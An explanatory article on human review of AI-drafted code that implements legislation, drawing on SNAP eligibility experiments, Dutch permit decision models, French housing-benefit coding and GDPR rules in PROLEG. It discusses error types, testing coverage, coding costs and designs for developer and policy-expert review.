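# Human review of AI-written code that implements legislation

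## How a statute becomes running code and what a reviewer checks

Governments use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a person owes and whether a building project needs a permit. For decades, programmers and policy staff have turned the legal text into that software by hand. Language models can now write a first draft. In human review of AI-written legal code, people check whether the draft works and whether it produces the results the law requires, before an agency relies on it. Opinions differ on how much checking a draft needs and whether reviewers find the mistakes.

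An agency can have a model write a program once. People check the program, and ordinary software then applies it, giving the same result every time for the same facts. Or the agency can put each applicant's case to the model and take the answer as the decision. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a set of experiments that a Georgetown University team published in March 2025, includes both uses. The team asked chatbots, for instance, whether a person who does not work can get SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, in Michigan. It also asked a model for a Python script to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. Review of legal code concerns the script. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on another day, so somebody would have to check every answer. A script stays the same until somebody edits it, so people can find a mistake before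 it affects anyone. However, a mistake they miss affects every applicant with the same facts until somebody fixes it.

### The vocabulary

Putting law into executable form is usually called rules as code, although Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, finds no settled consensus on what the term means. The OECD uses it to mean an official version of the rules that computers can process. De Sousa, whose definition Diver also quotes, uses it to mean the process of drafting rules in such a form. Waddington is stricter and says the code should be traceable to the legislation and should not add assumptions about procedure or implementation. In the broad sense, the term covers any publishing or maintaining of legal rules in a form that a computer can execute. Waddington's condition is still useful for review because it makes anything in the code without a counterpart in the legislation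 suspect until somebody justifies it.

A rules engine is software that applies coded rules to the facts of a case and returns a result. The rules often take the form of a decision table, a grid in which each row pairs a combination of answers with an outcome. VNG's *Handreiking Toepasbare Regels* (2019), a handbook from the association of Dutch municipalities, uses rules about trees as an example. Felling a protected tree requires a permit, pruning one requires a notification, and for any other tree the owner needs no permission. Each rule becomes one row, and a lawyer who has never programmed can read all three. An AI draft is code or a decision table that a language model has written from legal text and nobody has yet approved.

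### From statute to release

The duty to test SNAP software illustrates the first steps from statute to code. Congress required adequate testing of new state computer systems, before and after launch, in section 4121 of the 2008 Farm Bill. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, turned the statute into regulation with a final rule, *Automated Data Processing and Information Retrieval System Requirements*. A federal handbook adds guidance on how to comply.

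Eligibility rules pass through the same layers and one more, the state's own policy manual, which can run to thousands of pages. The specification follows the manual and lists the facts the program needs, the conditions it applies to them and the results it can return. Typically, a policy analyst writes the specification and programmers at the agency or a vendor turn it into code. In practice, according to the Digital Government Hub report, the work may fall to a policy team, a technology team or an outside vendor, and this raises the risk of errors and inconsistencies when the rules change. One state official described updating the old code as "a scramble".

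The Dutch handbook divides the work in a more orderly way. A lawyer writes the legal rules for one activity, such as felling trees. A rule analyst turns them into questions and a decision table, in Excel or on paper, and goes back to the lawyer where the text is unclear. Then the whole team, which should also include a permit officer or a customer-service officer, checks the table and the legal rules against each other. Somebody enters the table into a supplier's software only after everyone has agreed to both, and some municipalities leave that job to the supplier. After the upload, the municipality must run a trial permit check and a trial application. Under *Minimale eis toepasbare regels*, guidance from Aan de slag met de Omgevingswet, the national programme for the same law, an authority can publish its question trees only after it has adopted and published the legal rules they are based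 on.

The team's check of the table is policy-expert review, in which a lawyer, legislative drafter or programme specialist establishes that the coded rule matches the law. In developer review, a programmer checks that the code runs, is well built and does what its specification requires. If the specification misstates the law, even a careful developer will approve a program that applies the wrong rule.

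American practice puts more weight on the finished system. *State Systems Advance Planning Document (APD) process*, a current regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), makes continued federal funding depend on testing. Before testing starts, a state must submit a test plan that includes the criteria for leaving the test phase and the roles of the people who verify that they are met. Testing begins with unit tests, in which programmers exercise one small piece of code at a time, and progresses to user acceptance testing, in which future users work through scripted cases before release. The scripts must cover all areas of the programme, so that testers can reproduce an error, correct it and test again. The Food and Nutrition Service must agree before the state starts a pilot with real cases, which usually lasts at least three months, and again before wider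 release. It may later review whether the system applies policy correctly.

Other federal documents add procedural detail. The Food and Nutrition Service's *FNS SNAP Eligibility System Go Live Requirements* (2023) call for a letter in which an executive sponsor justifies going ahead or delaying. The agency's *SNAP System Integrity Review Tool* gives state and federal reviewers a checklist for use before user acceptance testing and after launch, with a warning that it does not list all SNAP policy. The testing paragraph of the regulation does not require a lawyer or policy specialist to read the code. A state can satisfy that paragraph with correct results on the scripted cases, so how much the testing catches depends heavily on who wrote the scripts and what they thought to include.

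A language model can shorten the chain from statute to code, but this doesn't always help the reviewer. For the Georgia script, the Georgetown team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a passage from the state's manual and asked for code, with no specification in between. When the result was wrong, the team found it hard to tell whether the model had misread the policy or miscoded it. The team also tried working in steps, from a summary to pseudocode (the program's logic in near-ordinary language) to Python. The final script did not run, and this method did worse than a single detailed prompt. But the team could trace particular mistakes to the step that introduced them, and a specification gives a human reviewer roughly the same ability.

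### What can be wrong with a draft

Errors in legal code differ in who is in a position to notice them.

| Error | What has gone wrong | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | A threshold, rate or date differs from the legal one | A policy expert, or a tester with cases on both sides of the limit |
| Dropped exception | The general rule is present and a carve-out is absent | A policy expert |
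| Missing input | The program never collects a fact that the rule needs | A developer if the code refers to the fact, otherwise a policy expert |
| Outdated source | The draft matches a text that is no longer in force | A policy expert who looks up the current official text |
| Unauthorised interpretive choice | The text allows more than one reading and the draft contains one that nobody approved | A lawyer with authority to settle the point |
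| Ordinary software bug | The code crashes, or computes something other than what its specification requires | A developer |

In the Georgetown experiments, GPT-4o gave wrong income and asset limits for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas when the prompt didn't include policy documents. A developer has no reason to question a wrong limit, since one dollar amount looks much like another. A specialist with the current table will spot the error if they can find the figure in the code. But even the best Georgia script had its thresholds scattered through the logic instead of in a separate list.

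The summary from the stepwise attempt said that people aged 51 to 59 must register for work, but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. Such a rule looks complete to a programmer. The pseudocode made the opposite error and exempted every caretaker, without checking whether the person in their care was incapacitated or under six.

Either reviewer may need to catch a missing input. One Georgia script used a variable for school status in its rule for 16- and 17-year-olds but never asked the applicant for it, so the program stopped with an error. A developer would find this error the first time they tested a 16-year-old applicant. If the script had also left out the school condition, it would have run without an error, and only someone who knew the rule would have noticed the omission.

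A policy expert can also miss an error caused by an outdated source if they compare the draft only with the passage the model received, because the two will match. IPLO's *Toepasbare regels beheren*, official Dutch guidance on maintaining coded rules, therefore tells authorities to check lists of legal changes regularly. Incomplete sources also cause errors. In one Georgetown experiment, the model drew on a searchable collection of policy documents that lacked the passage on how long a Georgia household's SNAP approval lasts. The model returned a wrong value instead of reporting that the information was missing.

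Interpretive choices are harder to recognise as errors. Diver points out that people interpret a legal text when they apply it to a situation, whereas code takes effect without interpretation at that moment because whoever wrote it has already interpreted the law. VNG advises leaving open standards, such as a rule that protects trees of cultural or historical value, out of the automated permit check because an official has to judge them. A draft that replaced "historical value" with "more than 80 years old" would run without errors and might be sensible, but it would be a new rule. The handbook does suggest a similar substitution elsewhere, in which a municipality might ask whether people can see a tree from a public place instead of whether it stands in the rear yard. In that case, however, the lawyer changes the legal rule itself before anyone codes it.

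When a reviewer recognises a choice about what the statute means, someone entitled to make that choice has to make it. Wendbare Wetsuitvoering, a Dutch guide to analysing legislation for implementation, calls for several kinds of lawyer on questions of meaning, including a legislative lawyer and one who works on implementation.

Ordinary bugs are the developer's responsibility, but they do not always crash the program. In the simplest Georgia script, inconsistent variable names caused wrong eligibility results as well as run-time errors. To someone who sees only the output, such a result looks the same as one caused by misreading the law.

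### A worked example: the wind-turbine notice

*From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (Graus, 2026) compares AI drafts with 95 decision models that the Dutch government had built for the Omgevingsloket, the portal where people check whether an activity needs a permit. One of these models, small enough to check by hand, determines whether someone planning a wind turbine must inform the authorities before building it. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than 2 metres across, is not part of a wind farm of three or more turbines and is not in the North Sea. Otherwise, only general rules apply.

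Four yes/no inputs allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and exactly one triggers the duty. Suppose a draft omits the North Sea exception.

| Generates electricity | Rotor over 2 m | Farm of three or more | In the North Sea | Law | Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | duty | duty |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no duty | duty |
| any of the other 14 combinations | | | | no duty | no duty |

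The draft is wrong in one combination of 16, the one in the table's second row, where it reports a duty that the law does not impose. Graus measures agreement of this kind as outcome equivalence, the share of test inputs on which two versions of a rule give the same result. With $X$ for the set of all inputs, the draft scores

$$\frac{|\{x \in X : \text{law}(x) = \text{draft}(x)\}|}{|X|} = \frac{15}{16} = 93.75\%.$$

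A program that always answered "no duty" would also score 93.75%, without containing any of the rule. The error rate of one in 16 is not the share of people who would get a wrong answer, because the measure counts every combination once, and Graus cautions that real cases are not spread evenly over the combinations. For example, presumably very few people plan a single turbine at sea.

Suppose next that a tester picks five different combinations at random and knows the right answer to each. The fault stays hidden if all five come from the 15 harmless combinations, so the probability of finding it is

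$$1 - \binom{15}{5}\Big/\binom{16}{5} = 1 - \frac{11}{16} = \frac{5}{16},$$

or about 31%. Five well-chosen cases do far better. The tester starts with the one combination that triggers the duty and then changes each of the four answers in turn. Whichever single condition the draft has dropped, one of those cases exposes it. To choose them, however, the tester has to know what the four conditions are, so somebody must have read the law correctly first.

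A computer can run all 16 combinations for a rule this small, so nobody needs to sample. Graus ran every combination for a set of models with up to ten yes/no inputs, or at most 1,024 combinations each. Twenty yes/no inputs would give more than a million, and a single input such as income in dollars can take many values. Testing also requires a correct answer for each combination. Graus could take these answers from the government's existing model, but an agency coding a new rule doesn't have one.

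Whether a developer would notice the missing exception depends on the specification. If it lists four inputs and the draft uses three, the developer has a reason to ask about the fourth. An unused input isn't always an error, since Graus found a draft for alarm installations that ignored two of its four inputs and still gave the right result every time. If the specification also omits the North Sea, the developer has no such clue. A policy expert comparing the draft with the legal article can easily spot the omission, because the article has four conditions and the draft has three. This example has fewer inputs than the average model in Graus's collection, which has about ten inputs and 66 rules.

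## What it costs to turn statutes into rules by hand

An AI draft can save only the time that people would otherwise spend on drafting. To estimate the saving, an agency needs to know how long hand-coding takes and how much of that time is spent writing code. Few projects have published either figure. The most useful record comes from France, where a lawyer and a programmer rebuilt the national housing benefits calculation.

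### The French housing benefits

France pays about €18 billion a year in housing benefits to more than 5.5 million recipients. The calculation has six modes and four formulas, with many special cases. In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) set out to compare the official program with the laws and regulations it implements. CNAF, the family-benefits agency that runs the calculation, had published a COBOL version from about 1997, which the researchers found unreadable, but not the newer version from about 2018, which uses a proprietary language. The team therefore wrote its own version in Catala, a programming language for legislation.

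In a Catala file, each passage of law stands next to the code that implements it. A lawyer and a programmer coded the text together, arguing about what each passage required as they went. The language's designers intended lawyers and programmers to work this way, and say in *Catala* (2021) that they do not expect lawyers to write the code by themselves.

Merigoux (2022), in *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, gives the effort:

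| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Legal texts collected | 106 pages |
| Code written | 7,000 lines |
| Document with law and code interleaved | 285 pages |
| Lawyer and programmer working as a pair | 50 hours |
| Legal research and miscellaneous programming | 120 hours |
| Total effort | 1.5 to 2 person-months |

It's unclear whether the 50 hours are a total or the time each of the two people spent. A month at the French 35-hour week has about 152 working hours, so 170 hours would be only 1.1 months. If each person spent 50 hours, the total would be 220 hours, or just under 1.5 months, which is much closer to the reported figure. In that case, the project took about two hours per page of law.

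This is a low figure for such a complex benefit, and it may not be typical. Merigoux helped to create Catala, so the team had no new language to learn. The list has no entry for writing test cases or getting an agency's approval. The 7,000 lines cover only the calculation, not the rest of the software a benefits agency needs. Merigoux puts CNAF's COBOL code for its various benefits at 6.9 million lines. Comparable cases are also scarce, because few academic projects have tried to replicate a program that a public administration already uses (Merigoux 2023, *Experience report*).

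While coding by hand, the team also found that one ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and that another table of parameters was missing. They reported both problems, and the government corrected them in an order of July 29, 2022. A draft that copied the printed amount would have matched its source but been wrong by a factor of nearly eight. People who code a law by hand also read it closely, perhaps more closely than anyone has since its publication, so an agency that switches to AI drafts needs another way to get that close reading.

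### Where the hours go

Someone has to find the text in force before a rule can be coded. The French team collected its 106 pages itself. Merigoux describes several layers of specification, from the statute down to ministerial orders, with no direct link between a passage and the code that implements it. When a passage changes, the programmer first has to work out which lines of code to update. American benefit rules are no easier to assemble. Agencies often publish them as long PDFs on separate websites, according to the Digital Government Hub report.

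Interpretation takes time even where the text looks almost like a formula. Merigoux gives the example of section 121 of the US tax code, which lets a homeowner exclude up to $250,000 of the gain on a home sale from taxable income. The seller must have owned the home and used it as a principal residence for at least two years in total during the five years before the sale. A programmer needs to add up the periods of ownership and of use within those five years, check that each total is at least two years, and cap the exclusion.

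Merigoux's informal sketch of this logic tests for *more than* two years, so a seller with exactly two years would lose the exclusion. His Catala version fixes this by testing for at least 730 days, but two years that include a 29 February have 731 days. The passage he quotes doesn't specify how to count the two years, so the coder has to look for a regulation that does or ask someone with authority to choose. The next paragraph of the statute raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples if they meet three conditions, and another paragraph covers couples who don't meet them.

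In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (2025), Cristani, Governatori and colleagues measured how long it takes to translate statutes into rules. They trained 30 people, 23 of them jurists, to write rules in a formal logic of duties, permissions and exceptions. Only 14 completed the trial coding accurately and went on to the main task, where each coded seven passages from the Italian criminal and private-law codes. The longest passage was 2,344 characters.

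Participants averaged 3.99 seconds per character, or about two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest rate was equivalent to 54 minutes a page and the slowest to just under three hours. People who rated their knowledge of the texts more highly tended to be only slightly faster, with a correlation of −0.29 between self-rated expertise and time.

The agreement with the French figure is partly luck. French and Italian pages needn't be the same length, and the Italian participants wrote logical formulas, which can be much simpler than a benefit calculation. Three jurists had also selected the texts and the related references in advance, so the experiment leaves out the search for the law. It does, however, support an estimate of how the work divides up. Cristani and colleagues extrapolated from their results to the whole Italian Criminal Code, about 436,000 characters:

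| Task | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the legal text | 485 | 17% |
| Finding test scenarios | 485 | 17% |
| Encoding the scenarios | 1,455 | 52% |
| Testing | 388 | 14% |
| Total | 2,813 | 100% |

A scenario is a short account of a case, such as one in which a man poisons his abusive brother with arsenic. The coder turns the story into a list of facts, runs it against the coded law and compares the program's verdict with their own. This work requires legal judgement. For example, the coded version of the arsenic case infers premeditation from the man's buying and using the poison, and a defence lawyer might well object to that inference.

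The extrapolation is rough because it allows three times as many hours for encoding scenarios as for encoding the law, while the experts it relies on said only that scenarios are at least twice as long. With a factor of two, encoding the law would take 22% of the estimated hours instead of 17%. Either way, about four-fifths of the estimated work is preparing and running tests. Some of that work recurs because test cases need updating when the law changes. Merigoux lists their maintenance among the costs of the current French approach.

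None of these projects measured sign-off, but SNAP pilots show how it can affect a schedule. The pilot before a SNAP system's wider release usually lasts at least three months, while two people could do 220 hours of work in less than one month. The comparison isn't exact, because a pilot covers the whole system and not just its rules, but faster drafting wouldn't shorten the pilot.

In France, delay isn't the only problem with sign-off. Merigoux and colleagues interviewed ten officials in the ministries that write the housing rules and supervise CNAF, and concluded that the supervising ministries have no access to CNAF's source code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. So the people who approve the regulations rely on CNAF to tell them what its program does. Public-works engineers, not lawyers, write the housing regulations, and if CNAF says it can't implement one, the ministry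 rewrites it.

### The same rule, coded many times

Governments often pay for this work more than once. The French tax administration has three income tax programs in three offices, with about 100,000, 50,000 and 30,000 lines of code. The programs use different programming languages, and the law changes every year. Merigoux proposes keeping one version of the rules and having a compiler translate it into the language each office needs.

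Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) describes Mes Aides, a French website that a government incubator launched in 2014 to show residents which of 28 benefit programmes they might qualify for. The team had two full-time staff on average and received €1.23 million between 2014 and 2019. That is about €44,000 per programme, although the money also paid for the website and for work with the agencies behind the benefits. In 2017 the government launched a second simulator, which a private contractor helped develop and whose code is not public. The two coexisted until 2020, when the second simulator absorbed Mes Aides after a dispute over which part of government had the authority to calculate benefits.

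The Mes Aides figures also give some idea of upkeep. Two people worked on it for about six years, or about twelve person-years in total, while the housing benefits alone took less than two person-months. Much of the difference must come from the larger number of programmes and the public website, but the team also had to stay in touch with the agencies to understand their rules and make the simulator more reliable.

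In the United States, states duplicate each other's work on SNAP because each has its own manual and eligibility system. Charities and companies also build screening tools for applicants. According to the Digital Government Hub report, no US government agency publishes its eligibility code, so anyone outside an agency who builds such a tool has to start from the legal text. If fifty states each spent two hours coding the same page of federal rules, the work would take a hundred hours in total, before any testing.

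The real multiple is probably lower, because a vendor with several state customers can reuse its work. Some of the work also isn't duplicated, because states can make different policy choices, such as whether to offer broad-based categorical eligibility, which opens SNAP to households that qualify through another programme. Of the states in the Georgetown study, Alaska did not offer it and Texas offered it with an asset limit. Shared code would therefore need settings for each state. A mistake in shared code would also affect every state that used it, whereas separately written versions may produce different results, which would give someone a reason to check for errors.

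### Deadlines and penalties under H.R.1

H.R.1, the 2025 tax and spending law, requires US states to change their eligibility systems quickly. Many adults with Medicaid, the health-insurance programme for people on low incomes, will have to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity unless they are exempt. As enacted, the law gives states until January 1, 2027 to begin. The systems will need new inputs (hours, type of activity, grounds for exemption) and new rules to connect them, and the deadline stays the same even if interpreting the law takes longer than planned.

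H.R.1 also makes payment errors in SNAP more expensive for states. The federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the new law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost, depending on the rate. Most of these charges begin on October 1, 2027, and error rates from fiscal year 2025 onward can count towards them.

The national SNAP payment error rate for that year was 10.62%, or about $10.1 billion in wrong payments, according to Maui Now's *USDA reports Hawaiʻi’s SNAP error rate at 10.92%, slightly above national average* (2026). This was slightly lower than the year before. The National Governors Association notes in its *NGA Statement on SNAP Payment Error Rates Data* (2026) that the data end in September 2025, before states began coordinated efforts to reduce errors in response to H.R.1.

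The SNAP payment error rate adds overpayments to underpayments, whatever their cause. Hawaiʻi's 10.92% consists of 9.94% in overpayments and 0.98% in underpayments. A payment can be wrong because a household misreported its income, a caseworker typed the wrong figure, or the software applied the wrong rule, so the national rate doesn't show how much SNAP code is faulty. A state could exceed 6% with perfect code or stay below it despite a badly coded rule for a rare situation.

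Still, the sums give some idea of what an error can cost. FOX 9's *SNAP payment errors hit $10.1B nationwide, surpassing federal threshold* reports that Minnesota overpaid by 9.86%, or about $86.6 million, which implies total benefits of roughly $880 million a year. A 5% share of that would be $44 million, and a 15% share would be $132 million. If a person-month of skilled work costs $20,000, two person-months, the upper figure for the French project, would cost $40,000, about a thousandth of Minnesota's smallest possible share.

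States can't avoid the penalty for what a research replica costs to write, because production systems cost far more to change and better code would remove only some of the errors. But the penalty starts abruptly at the threshold. A state with a 5.9% error rate owes nothing, and a coding mistake that adds a tenth of a point would cost it 5% of its benefits. For a state near the threshold, saving a few weeks on drafting is worth little if the faster drafting lets such a mistake through.

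### Which hours a model could remove

The strongest argument for AI drafting is the volume of law. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, write that each section of tax law takes hours to code and that the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. They did not measure the coding time. If each page took two hours, a first version would take 7,000 hours, or nearly four years for one person, and legislators would keep amending the law in the meantime.

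Vendors promise large savings. *From Regulatory Text to Running Code*, a marketing paper by the consultancy Cadmus, describes technical specifications for patient assessments that the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency revises every year. Cadmus says an update once took several developers multiple months and now takes a couple of specialists about a week, but it gives no record of hours to support this. The tool also predates language models and relies on fixed patterns such as "Field X must contain a value between 0 and 100", but benefit law is rarely that regular. Cadmus also claims that language models cut weeks of manual analysis of a regulation to hours, after which experts correct and validate the draft.

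A simple calculation shows what limits the total saving. Let $f$ be the share of all hours that people now spend on the tasks a model takes over, and let $r$ be the time they need to check and repair its output, as a fraction of the hours it replaces. The work that remains is

$$1 - f + f r.$$

In the Italian estimate, encoding the legal text accounts for 17% of the work ($f = 0.17$), so 83% would remain even if the model's draft needed no checking ($r = 0$). If checking took half the effort of encoding by hand ($r = 0.5$), more than 91% would remain. The French figures allow a larger saving. If the model replaced all 100 person-hours of pair work, 120 of 220 hours would remain, or 55%. That assumes the pair spent their time typing, but they spent much of it working out what the law meant. The 120 hours also include some programming that a model might take over, so the remaining share could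 be higher or lower than 55%.

The saving grows if the model also encodes the test scenarios. In the Italian estimate, $f$ then rises to 0.69, and only 31% of the work remains when $r = 0$. But the assumption that nobody has to check the tests is much harder to defend. If a model misreads an exception and then works out the expected results from the same misreading, the code will pass. Cristani and colleagues saw a similar problem with people in their experiment. The same participants coded the norms and the scenarios, and they think the average error rate of 6% would probably have been higher if different people had coded each. To keep the tests independent, someone else has to decide the right answers, and this is legal work.

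Deciding how to interpret a statute also takes time, and drafting the code faster doesn't reduce it. The housing-benefit team found several interpretive choices that programmers had made, apparently without anyone noticing. One application form asked for the date of conception, which is medical information, probably because it made the calculation easier. The companion article, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, sorts such choices into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". All the choices the team found had survived in a hand-coded system, so manual coding doesn't guarantee that anyone with authority considers them.

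Cadmus' demonstration includes such a choice. It codes a federal rule that exempts some repairs of storm-damaged culverts from a full environmental assessment if they need "only minimal dredging, excavation, or placement of fill". The code defines "minimal" as less than 50 cubic yards, but the quoted passage contains no number. A project with 35 cubic yards passes in 3.8 seconds, and one with 60 would fail. Before an agency used the rule, an official would have to find a legal basis for the 50-cubic-yard limit or choose another.

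## The case for developer and policy-expert review of every AI draft

The culvert rule that Cadmus published has other problems besides the 50-cubic-yard limit, and finding them takes knowledge of both policy and programming. The regulation covers damage from "natural disasters", but the code accepts only floods, hurricanes, tornadoes, earthquakes and wildfires. A policy expert would ask about landslides and ice storms. The sample result also describes the condition as a *declared* natural disaster, although the quoted regulation doesn't contain the word "declared". A developer would probably look first at the depth condition. It includes a threshold of zero that the formula never uses, and it refers to an original depth that the rule doesn't list among its data. If a programmer applied that zero the same way as the volume limit, the program would reject every repair that involved digging.

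People who want a developer and a policy expert to review every AI draft start from this division of knowledge. Identifying the legally relevant features of a wind turbine and writing a production-grade decision model are separate skills, as Graus points out, and one person rarely has both. Agencies haven't always used both kinds of expert. Roberson, Kennan and Meyers (2022), in *Potential and Progress for Benefits Eligibility*, describe software developers, "and sometimes program and policy teams", interpreting laws and manuals as they turn them into code. Cadmus would instead leave out the developer, on the grounds that environmental specialists can read its format and approve a rule themselves. Those specialists can read the list of disasters, but they may not notice the unused zero.

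People affected by a mistake in the code will struggle to find it. Someone wrongly turned down for SNAP because the software omits an exception sees only the refusal, and can't check the code if it is unpublished. Applicants who have never heard of the exception have little reason to appeal, and even a successful appeal may not lead anyone to correct the code for later applicants. Mistakes in the applicant's favour can also do harm, because a state can reclaim SNAP overpayments even when the agency caused them.

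The case for review also concerns who has the authority to interpret the law. Under the Cadmus design, a responsible official signs each determination. An official who signs off a 35-cubic-yard repair after the program has passed it approves only that repair, while whoever put the number 50 in the code decided what "minimal" means for every repair. On the view set out here, an official has to approve that reading of "minimal" before the rule runs, and give reasons that an applicant or a court can examine.

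The team from Georgetown's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute that ran the 2025 SNAP experiments holds a version of this view. In the Digital Government Hub report, the team argues that accuracy and equity must come before efficiency, and hopes that people can become "logic and code reviewers instead of programmers". These reviewers would look at the legislation, its logic in plain language and the code side by side, and all three would be official. The team lists this new role among the benefits that might follow if models can translate policy well. It had no test cases written by policy experts, and it doesn't know how much effort AI drafts save. It suspects that some of the work would move from programmers to policy analysts. In one of its conclusions, the team calls for human oversight of "any policies containing complex logic", which could leave room for lighter checks on simple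 rules.

The argument for reviewing every draft rests on the errors that a sample could miss. To build *DeonticBench* (2026), a collection of test questions about applying rules, researchers had a model translate statutes and case facts into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from stated rules and facts. They sent human experts only a random subset of the first programs. They could rely on a sample because they already had the right answer to every question and discarded any program that still failed on its second attempt. An agency implementing a new rule would not have those answers, so the sample would be its only check.

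Suppose that a model drafts 100 rules, three of them are wrong, and an expert reviews 20 at random. The probability that the expert sees none of the wrong ones is

$$\binom{97}{20}\Big/\binom{100}{20} = \frac{80 \cdot 79 \cdot 78}{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98} \approx 0.51.$$

The probability of seeing all three is less than 1%, so even an expert who catches every error they see would almost certainly leave at least one in the code, unless finding the first prompted a review of the rest.

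### Lawyers first, then specialists in the formal language

*Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes a paired review in detail. Researchers coded Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, which lists the grounds on which an organisation may lawfully process personal data. They used PROLEG, which builds on Prolog and keeps general rules separate from their exceptions. Its designers first used it for Japanese civil law.

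The work has four stages:

1. A customised ChatGPT-5 receives one provision. From a single prompt, it looks for related articles and recitals (the explanatory passages that precede the articles), combines them into one rule, restates the rule in if-then form and writes a Prolog program. The researchers chose Prolog because models know it better, and the program can then be converted to PROLEG.
2. Legal experts compare the if-then rules with the regulation.
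3. PROLEG specialists check the code for faulty syntax, mismatched names, gaps in the logic and distortions of meaning.
4. Another team invents cases, decides which facts the program needs and runs the code on them.

In one case, a financial institution plans to keep using a customer's data for marketing after the customer has withdrawn consent. The program classifies this as unlawful and produces a diagram showing which conditions were met and which were not, so a lawyer can follow the reasoning.

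The legal experts divided the faults they found into structural and semantic ones. Many of the structural faults were inconsistencies. The model wrote sub-rules requiring that people give consent freely and can withdraw it, but left out the requirement that consent be distinguishable from other statements and in clear language. It also added a condition to the rule on contracts that processing must follow the GDPR's general principles. Those principles apply to all processing, so the condition belonged in every rule or in none. A reviewer who had only Article 6 could not have noticed that the model also omitted Articles 22 and 49, which deal with explicit consent to automated decisions and to data transfers.

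The semantic faults changed what the law says:

| Ground for processing | What the model wrote | The legal experts' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Consent is not freely given if it is a condition for services that the contract doesn't need | Such a condition is a matter of degree and only one factor among several |
| Contract | A paraphrase that omits the person's own request | Steps before a contract count only if the person asked for them |
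| Legal obligation | An exclusion for foreign law "without an EU legal mandate" | The source text does not contain this phrase |
| Vital interests | Only interests essential for life or physical integrity | Other interests, such as private property, may count |

Some of these faults would not affect a decision. The experts wanted each coded rule to resemble the article it came from, and some of their structural objections concern traceability more than correctness. The fault in the consent rule is more serious, because the program would reject some consent that the law may allow.

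The objection about vital interests can itself be challenged. Recital 46 of the GDPR refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person, and the prompt had told the model to consult the recitals. Another lawyer might prefer the narrower reading, and someone with authority would then have to choose. The researchers give no procedure for settling such a disagreement.

They also report no separate findings from the PROLEG specialists, so it's impossible to tell how much the second review added. They don't count the faults or measure how many the lawyers missed. But they do show that lawyers can find misreadings in plain if-then rules before anyone asks them to read code.

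One prompt produces both the if-then rules and the program, so when the lawyers correct a rule, someone has to make the same correction in the code. The specialists who review the code afterward also need the corrected rules, or they may approve code that still contains the error the lawyers found.

### Keeping interpretation with the expert

In *Fighting the Knowledge Representation Bottleneck with Large Language Models*, Billi, Pisano and Sanchi (2024) put one person in charge, a knowledge engineer, who turns expert knowledge into rules for a program. They worked with Facilex, a system that advises lawyers on cross-border cases in the EU, and asked GPT-4o to code grounds for refusing a European Arrest Warrant.

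The model receives existing Prolog rules, the facts the system can use, and an article of law. It returns new rules but may not add facts, so the engineer controls which facts the program can use. A second prompt asks the model to list possible mistakes in its work. The engineer picks the ones that matter, and a third prompt tells the model to fix them. An automatic check tests whether the code runs, and the engineers then compare it with a version an expert wrote earlier. The engineer settles any disagreement with the model, and the design includes no second reviewer.

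Of the 27 conditions the model wrote, 23 matched the expert's version. This comparison treats the expert's version as correct, but it is not always clearly right. Article 4(6) of the arrest-warrant law lets a country refuse to hand over a convicted person who is its national or resident, or is staying there, if the country undertakes to carry out the sentence itself. The model included that undertaking as a condition. The expert left it out as implicit, although the article states it, and a second lawyer might well have included it too.

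The model then generated a criticism that its own condition was unclear, and the researchers selected that criticism for revision. The revision made the rule worse. It tied the undertaking to a list of offences, which the article doesn't mention, and filled that list with the placeholders "offence1, offence2, offence3". Until someone replaces them, this ground for refusal cannot apply to any real offence. A developer would recognise the placeholders immediately, and a lawyer would ask why the rule had a list at all.

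In a second task, the model coded a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on when a person is "staying" in a country. According to the model's summary, a court must weigh together factors that include the length and nature of the person's presence and their family and economic ties. Billi and colleagues judged the logical connections in the drafted rule accurate, but the rule joins these factors with commas, which mean "and" in Prolog. Unless somebody defines the family condition loosely elsewhere, a person who has worked in the country for years but has no relatives there would fail the test.

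Graus recommends involving the experts earlier, to list the facts the program needs and the outcomes it can return. The model then drafts the logic that connects them, and the experts verify and refine the draft. Because the facts are already listed, reviewers don't have to work out whether the draft uses the right ones and can concentrate on whether it contains all the necessary logic.

However, Graus took the lists from finished government models, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts can write a complete list from the law alone. If an expert forgets a fact, the model may leave it out too. Even with complete lists, the drafts gave the official result on only about half of the test inputs on average, and Graus considers human review necessary for models with legal authority, regardless of their scores.

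### The Policy2Code projects

In 2024 Georgetown ran the Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge, in which teams tried out language models on US benefit rules. Twelve teams presented their work that September. The Digital Benefits Network's *Policy2Code Demo Day Recap* reports that most of them used people to validate the results. The organisers concluded that approaches with human verification would be more successful "in the immediate future", but made no claim about the longer term.

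Ad Hoc, a software contractor, designed its entry around the policy expert. Given a policy document and a prepared grammar, the model describes the rule in a small language that policy experts and engineers can both read. The experts revise the description, and the engineers build from it. Ad Hoc's *Using generative AI to transform policy into code* (2024) calls the experts "the ultimate arbiters of correctness". The team found that the grammar needed tuning and that the model's output still had to go through automatic validators. The design also depends on policy experts reading the language well enough to spot mistakes, but neither Ad Hoc nor the organisers report testing whether they can.

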